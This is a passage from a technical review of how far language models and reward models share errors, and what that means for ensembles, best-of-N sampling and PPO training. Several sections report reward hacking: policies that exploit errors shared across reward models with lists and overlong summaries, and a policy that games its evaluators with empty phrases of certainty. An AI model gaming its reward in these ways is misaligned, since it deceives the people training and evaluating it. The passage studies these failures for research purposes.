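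The standard errors are too small because the regression treats each pair of models as an independent observation, and the paper mentions no correction for pairs that share a model. Each pair shares a model with 694 other pairs. If the agreement of two such pairs correlates at 0.25, the 60,726 pairs estimate average agreement only as precisely as 348 independent pairs would, and the standard error of that average should be 13 times as large.

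Applying the same factor to the coefficients would reduce the t-statistic for architecture from 102 to about 8 and for size from 52 to about 4. The t-statistic for company would fall from 21 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance. These figures are rough, because a coefficient may need a smaller or larger correction than an average does. Tieman and Markou avoid the problem in their own study of 38 models by resampling whole models, which keeps all of a model's pairs together. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could do the same with their 349 models.

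### High accuracy and similar accuracy

Kim and colleagues emphasise that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The table supports this for the first measure, but it also shows that models with similar accuracy agree more. Two models with below-average accuracy agree more than a pair with one above average and one below.

On questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, their agreement depends only on how similar their accuracies are. Two strong models agree about as often as two weak ones, and a strong and a weak model agree less often. This follows partly from how agreement is measured, because a question that only the weaker model gets wrong counts as a disagreement.

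The level of accuracy matters much more on Helm than in the Hugging Face sample. Two Helm models one standard deviation above average match on mistakes 13.6 percentage points more often than two average ones, and two models below average match 8.3 points less often. Helm's models range from 29% accuracy to above 80%. The Hugging Face sample started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, so even its least accurate models are fairly accurate.

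The main predictor in Christian and colleagues' regression on reward models is how close two models are in RewardBench rank, which can't capture how accurate the two models are. Kim and colleagues' accuracy terms can capture both the level of accuracy and its similarity between models, so fitting those terms to reward models' benchmark scores would show whether level or similarity matters for reward models.

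### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Two models can err on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy, with every model right 95% of the time, and half is hard, with every model right 55% of the time. Two models that err independently within each half are both 75% accurate and agree on whether they are right or wrong on 70.5% of questions. Chance agreement would be 62.5% under the usual correction for accuracy, so kappa is 0.21 even though the models have no connection.

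Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a model from educational testing that allows for this:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the formula also accounts for wrong options that most models tend to choose. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

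Multiple-choice questions often have a wrong option that attracts many models. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

But the correction can also remove real similarity, because the difficulty estimates come from the models being compared. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, since any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. Estimating item difficulty from ten closely related reward models would create the same problem.

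The evidence that origin has a real effect is better for the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These clusters matched the models' families and contributors better than they matched overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

Errors in the answer key may also make models appear to share mistakes, especially accurate models. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong on a four-option test, and the models' real errors are independent and random. Two models that each answer half the questions correctly would give the same answer on 34% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. For two models that each answer 82% correctly, the figure would be 53%, because many of the answers marked wrong would be the same correct answer. Agreement on errors could therefore rise with accuracy even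 if the models' real errors were unrelated.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating numerical quantities. The models' average errors on each item correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty answer keys were not the main cause in this study. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

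### CAPA and the effect of confidence

Goel and colleagues also report that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure, CAPA, starts with the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

The sum runs over a question's options o, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give each option. The expected agreement assumes that each model gives the right answer its average probability, p̄₁ or p̄₂, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options, this is

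expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose every question has four options. Model 1 assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer, 0.3 to one wrong option and 0.05 to each of the others. Model 2 assigns 0.5 to the right answer, 0.4 to the same wrong option and 0.05 to each of the others. The observed agreement is 0.425, the expected agreement is 0.367, and CAPA is 0.09. If Model 2 put its 0.4 on a different wrong option, CAPA would be −0.05.

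Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers, so that shared weights wouldn't drive the result. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The 130 models come from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so this is only partly independent confirmation of their result.

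CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. In the example, comparing Model 1 with a copy of itself gives a CAPA of only 0.07, because two random picks from the same uncertain model often differ. A model that always gives one option a probability of 1 has a CAPA of 1 with its copy, unless it is always right, when CAPA is undefined. If more accurate models are also more confident, CAPA could rise without their mistakes becoming more alike.

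The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which would fit this explanation if tuning makes them more confident. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with alternative measures, and Kim and colleagues found theirs by counting chosen answers. Confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Goel and colleagues consider it a minor factor because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. That check doesn't remove the agreement that comes from mixing easy and hard questions, which Jo and colleagues' correction is meant to remove.

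### Do preferences converge too?

Reward models often score things that have no right answer, so evidence about language models' preferences is closer to the subject. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome:

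P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The formula is much like the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. The utility of outcome x has mean μₓ, and σₓ measures how much that utility varies from one choice to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues described each model's preferences with a list of mean utilities and compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, had more similar utilities. The researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data cause the convergence, but they did not vary the data to test this.

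Measurement noise could explain some of this convergence, because the weaker models' choices were less consistent and a single list of utilities predicted them less well. Suppose the true utilities of any two models correlate at 0.8, and measured utilities correlate with true ones at 0.7 for weak models and 0.95 for strong models. Two weak models will then appear to correlate at 0.39, and two strong models at 0.72. Measuring each model twice and comparing the results would show how much of the convergence comes from better measurement.

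Forced choices can also make a model seem to have preferences that it would not otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models what they preferred and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depends. They gave one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time. A weak preference can still be consistent, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of the choices that seven recent models made on topics such as religions and countries, and these utilities predicted 94% of the models' remaining choices. This suggests that each model's rankings are stable in the forced-choice format, but it doesn't show that different models have the same rankings.

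Two model families could become more similar overall and still differ on particular values. The gap between Gemma and Llama base models over "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, though larger models' greater confidence could explain part of that increase.

### Recent models as judges

The study closest to reward models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better response in pairs from RewardBench 2. They recorded each model's errors against the labels and correlated the errors between models.

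| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

These figures come from 400 pairs. The three judges from different companies had more similar errors than the three from Google. Across all six proprietary judges, the errors of two judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for two Gemini models. The correlation between a proprietary judge and a small open one was 0.07. Accuracy therefore predicted shared errors better than the developer did, and similar accuracy seems to matter in addition to high accuracy.

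Faulty labels could explain much of the correlation between the best judges. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong, and two judges were actually right 95% of the time and erred independently. Against these labels, each judge would score 91%, and their measured errors would correlate at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, which hardly changed the result. But they used a group of weaker judges, with an average accuracy of about 63%, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

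They also adjusted for item difficulty, and the correlation between the proprietary judges hardly changed. This is weak evidence against difficulty as a cause, because they estimated difficulty from the small open models, which have trouble with different items than the proprietary judges do.

The evidence on whether judges from the same model family share more errors is mixed. Hossain and colleagues used five open models with two prompts each, so their same-family judges were the same model with different prompts. The error correlation within families was 0.08 lower than between families on RewardBench, but 0.19 higher on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They also trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, which correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. As with Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, judges with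 a shared starting point were more similar but still disagreed a good deal.

Tieman and Markou looked for a predictor of shared errors that doesn't rely on labels such as company or family. They compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together to measure how much the texts had in common, then removed the part due to which characters the texts contained. Models whose texts had less in common also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22) but had the same sign on all ten. Comparing base models' writing in a similar way might predict agreement between reward models better than knowing only whether they share a base model.

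### What carries over to reward models

The evidence on facts is the most likely to carry over to reward models. A reward model can penalise an error only if it recognises the error, and much of its knowledge comes from its base model. We therefore expect two reward models whose base models share a misconception to favour the same false answer, unless the preference data correct it. Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when nine language models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

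Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to dismiss a shared developer as a factor in reward models' agreement. In their data, sharing a company raises language models' agreement on all questions by about five points. Christian and colleagues had few same-developer pairs and could easily have missed an effect of that size. But the effect's significance is doubtful even among the language models.

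The effect sizes do not carry over to reward models. Choosing the same option out of ten is different from ranking two responses in the same order. Reward models from different developers also often share preference data, and many have used Skywork's, but Kim and colleagues' regression has no variable for shared training data.

Models also cannot share mistakes on questions without a correct answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is. Mazeika and colleagues' results are the better comparison for these questions, but their models stated preferences about outcomes instead of scoring responses.

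RewardBench 2 would allow a direct test on questions that have right answers, because most of its items have three wrong responses. The 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues compared form 6,328 pairs. A regression on those pairs could include the actual base model, the preference data and both models' accuracy. Resampling whole models would give standard errors that account for each model appearing in many pairs.

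## What agreement means for ensembles and policy training

A developer can average the scores of a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and use the average to pick responses or train a policy. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake that only one model makes, but not of a mistake that every model makes.

### How much error averaging removes

Treat each model's score for a response as the response's true quality plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at ρ, the mean of n errors has the variance

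(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

Adding models shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. For five models, the variance is σ²(0.16 + 0.20) = 0.36σ² if ρ is 0.2, and σ²(0.04 + 0.80) = 0.84σ² if ρ is 0.8. Dividing σ² by the variance gives the number of independent models that would give the same variance.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean of five | Five models are worth | Any number of models is worth at most |
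|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.36σ² | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The remaining error matters more when the scores select a response, because best-of-N sampling favours responses whose errors happen to be high. With normally distributed errors, the largest of 16 errors averages 1.77σ for one model, 1.06σ for five models with ρ = 0.2, and 1.62σ for five with ρ = 0.8. On average, the winner's score can't overstate its quality by more than these amounts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit of √(2v log N) for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. Their limit leaves out any constant that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally.

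In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. On two of the three sentence datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But the best judge varied by dataset, so a developer without labels wouldn't know which one to trust.

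These judges were prompted language models. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four evaluators, from a pool that included reward models, were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low because they measured errors against another learned evaluator. Whenever that evaluator is wrong, all four appear to err together in the opposite direction.

### Two ensemble studies from 2023

Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that reward models disagree more when they are pretrained with different random seeds, also tested whether that disagreement is useful. They built some ensembles from five models that shared a pretraining seed and others from five models that didn't. The table gives their results for three-billion-parameter models when they chose the response with the highest mean score across the ensemble. A win means that a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from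 the starting policy.

| Scores from | Wins on TL;DR, best of 64 | Wins on Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds removed about a third of a single model's losses, and the other ensemble removed about a seventh. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a prompted PaLM 2 model as judge. Single models again did worst on both tasks, but the advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant only on TL;DR.

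In policy training, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation, and it happens when the policy exploits errors in the reward model instead of improving. It was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, where it occurred only with the smallest models.

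Some errors survived in every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the Helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded the same habits, so averaging couldn't remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the preference data, to responses where all the models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

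Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared three ways of combining five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three raised final performance by about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. In PPO, these two methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent it, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

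Coste and colleagues' five models shared a pretrained base and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the kind of ensemble that did less well for Eisenstein and colleagues. The two studies probably reached different conclusions mainly because they measured success differently. In Coste and colleagues' study, a seven-billion-parameter reward model both labeled the training data and scored the results. If that model overvalued long answers, the ensemble would learn to do so too, and the evaluation would count the longer answers as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for specific recurring flaws in the policy's text.

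The label errors differed as well. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't bias the models in any particular direction. People can make systematic mistakes, such as slightly favoring longer summaries, and every model trained on their labels can learn the same mistake.

### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a policy trained optimally on the mean of n reward models approaches the best achievable policy as n grows, if the reward models come from independent training runs and are right on average about every response. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. Being right on average is a demanding condition, because averaging more runs of the same training procedure does not remove errors that every run makes. The paper leaves such systematic errors to future work.

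In Afrin and Shihab's own test, five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. A very small language model wrote the answers, and only 37% of the problems had a correct one. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the mean.

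Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether using evaluators from different model families would prevent reward hacking. They trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems, using as the reward the probability an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued. Averaging its judgements with those of a Llama, a Mistral and a SmolLM model made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had learned to use empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted, such as a declaration that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

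Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse when there was only one evaluator. These few reliable labels helped more than adding three models. But the evaluators were prompted language models, and one of them was the policy itself, so an ensemble of reward models might delay the collapse longer.

Computing resources also limit how different the members can be. The ten models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* share one network because ten separate reward models would have taken up about 90 gigabytes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that need fewer resources, including low-rank adaptation and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles built with low-rank adaptation resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. That fits the variance formula,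 since members that share more of their weights probably share more of their errors.

### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

Two sets of reward models can agree equally well but differ greatly in accuracy. In the following invented example, each model's error has a variance of 1.

| | Good models, unrelated errors | Poor models, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 4 | 0.25 |
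| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between two models' scores | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one model with true quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the mean of five with true quality | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The agreement between models is 0.80 in both sets, but averaging brings the first set close to perfect and hardly helps the second. We can't use the larger variance of the first set's scores to tell the sets apart, because reward models' scores have no common scale.

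Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. If all the models give longer answers a bonus, the scores are identical whether longer answers are better or length is worthless and the models share an error. Only outside information, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check, can distinguish the two cases.

Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. Kohli's nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that label matched the majority of 100 human annotators for 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right in about 99.99% of their unanimous labels. Some of the gap may come from sentences that people read differently.

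The outside standard can be unreliable too. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different families as possible standards and found that they correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an ensemble depending on which evaluator they used. Human ratings are the natural standard for open-ended prompts, and on EloEverything the ten public reward models agreed with people much less than with each other.

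### Disagreement as a warning

Even if agreement proves little, disagreement might show where scores are unreliable. If two reward models rank a true and a false answer to a factual question in opposite orders, one of them is wrong. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty applies this idea by lowering the reward for responses on which the ensemble's scores differ more. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times during PPO on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the penalty. Rising variance during training is therefore a useful sign that the policy has moved to responses the reward models score less reliably.

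Disagreement only reveals the errors that differ between models, however. With equal error variances, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean is

σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n

For five models, this disagreement is 0.64σ² when ρ is 0.2 and 0.16σ² when ρ is 0.8. The variance of the ensemble's error is 0.36σ² when ρ is 0.2 and 0.84σ² when ρ is 0.8. So if the individual models are equally accurate, the ensemble whose models disagree less has the less reliable average.

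The penalty may also make disagreement less useful as a warning. A policy trained to avoid responses that the models score differently can still increase its reward through responses that they all overrate, such as the lists and overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

Evidence that disagreement identifies individual mistakes is also weak. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Labeling the examples on which the ensemble disagreed worked no better than labeling random examples. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network.

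### Disagreement as a difference in values

People often disagree about which response is better, and reward models may disagree for the same reason. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, and another 25 to compare each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the results with the scores of six reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. The reward models tracked the average human rating less well on responses that divided the raters and on responses of similar average quality. Prompted judges and language models' own probabilities showed the same pattern.

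Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training that assumes one shared idea of quality and uses mostly clear-cut examples. But correlations fall whenever responses differ less in quality, even if the reward model is just as precise. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the average human ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.71, but if the ratings' standard deviation is 0.2, the correlation is 0.32. This effect probably explains much of the result for responses of similar quality, and may explain part of the result for divisive responses, whose average ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The finding is a good reason not to rely on small score differences between such responses, but it doesn't prove that reward models are worse at judging them.

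Averaging hides this kind of division. Suppose five reward models represent five groups of users, and three give a blunt reply 5 points while two give it 1. Its mean is 3.4, the same as that of a bland reply that gets 3.4 from all five. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, with the weight of 0.5 that worked best in their best-of-N tests, lowers the blunt reply's score to 1.48 and leaves the bland reply's unchanged. A policy trained on the penalised scores would learn to write bland replies, although three of the five groups prefer the blunt one. Taking the minimum would also favour the bland reply, by giving every group a veto. A developer may want that for dangerous advice, but it is harder to justify for matters of taste.

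How to interpret disagreement depends partly on how the models differ. If they differ only in fine-tuning seed, their disagreement can't represent different groups of people, so it is reasonable to treat it as uncertainty. Models trained on preferences from different groups may disagree because the groups do. The Llama–Gemma difference over agency and communion is harder to classify because it seems to come at least partly from the base models, and no group of people chose it.

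Retraining each model with several seeds would separate consistent differences from random ones. To find out whether a consistent difference reflects people's values, researchers would also need ratings that record who gave them. Jiang and colleagues' 25 ratings per response are a good start, since most preference datasets have only a few.

### Swapping one reward model for another

In best-of-N sampling, two reward models with similar benchmark scores should do about equally well on average, even if they often choose different responses. Similar scores are a less reliable guide to results in policy training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table shows five of the reward models, all trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their data. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable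 with each other.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy with best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

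The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the table raised that score by only 0.4 points, while a reward model built on the policy's starting point and trained on the same data raised it by 6.3. Among reward models that matched the policy in both base and training prompts, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored about 60. Only very poor reward models produced clearly worse policies.

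Both bases in the table descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference that mattered here arose in later training.

Malik and colleagues don't explain the effect. Poor ranking of the starting policy's responses can't be the cause, because the Llama-based reward models chose better responses from that policy than the Tulu-based ones did in the best-of-16 results. The Llama-based models may have misjudged the responses that the policy wrote later in training, or the size of their score differences may have suited PPO less well.

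Two reward models that rank all responses identically can still lead to different policies, because doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the initial policy's responses strongly predicted how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the penalty's weight lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. A small difference in scale therefore doesn't explain the gap, though a large one still could.

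A mismatch between the reward model and the policy doesn't always prevent PPO from working. Eisenstein and colleagues successfully used T5 reward models to train a PaLM 2 policy on the Helpfulness task, although the two model families have entirely different origins. They had no matching reward models for comparison, so we can't tell how much the mismatch hurt performance. Malik and colleagues' evidence is limited too, covering only one policy and three reward models with a mismatched base.

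Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own base model, even among reward models trained on the same preference data. A reward model that shares the policy's base may therefore overlook the policy's characteristic mistakes. An ensemble with several bases might catch more of them, but some of its members would be mismatched with the policy. Malik and colleagues used one reward model at a time, so they didn't test this trade-off.

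They advise copying a strong reward model's training recipe and applying it to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished model. A developer who still wants to use a finished model can first score the same sample of the policy's responses with both the old and new reward models, then compare how they rank the responses to each prompt and how widely their scores vary. Repeating this on responses from later in a short training run would reveal disagreements that the first sample misses, but not errors that both models share.
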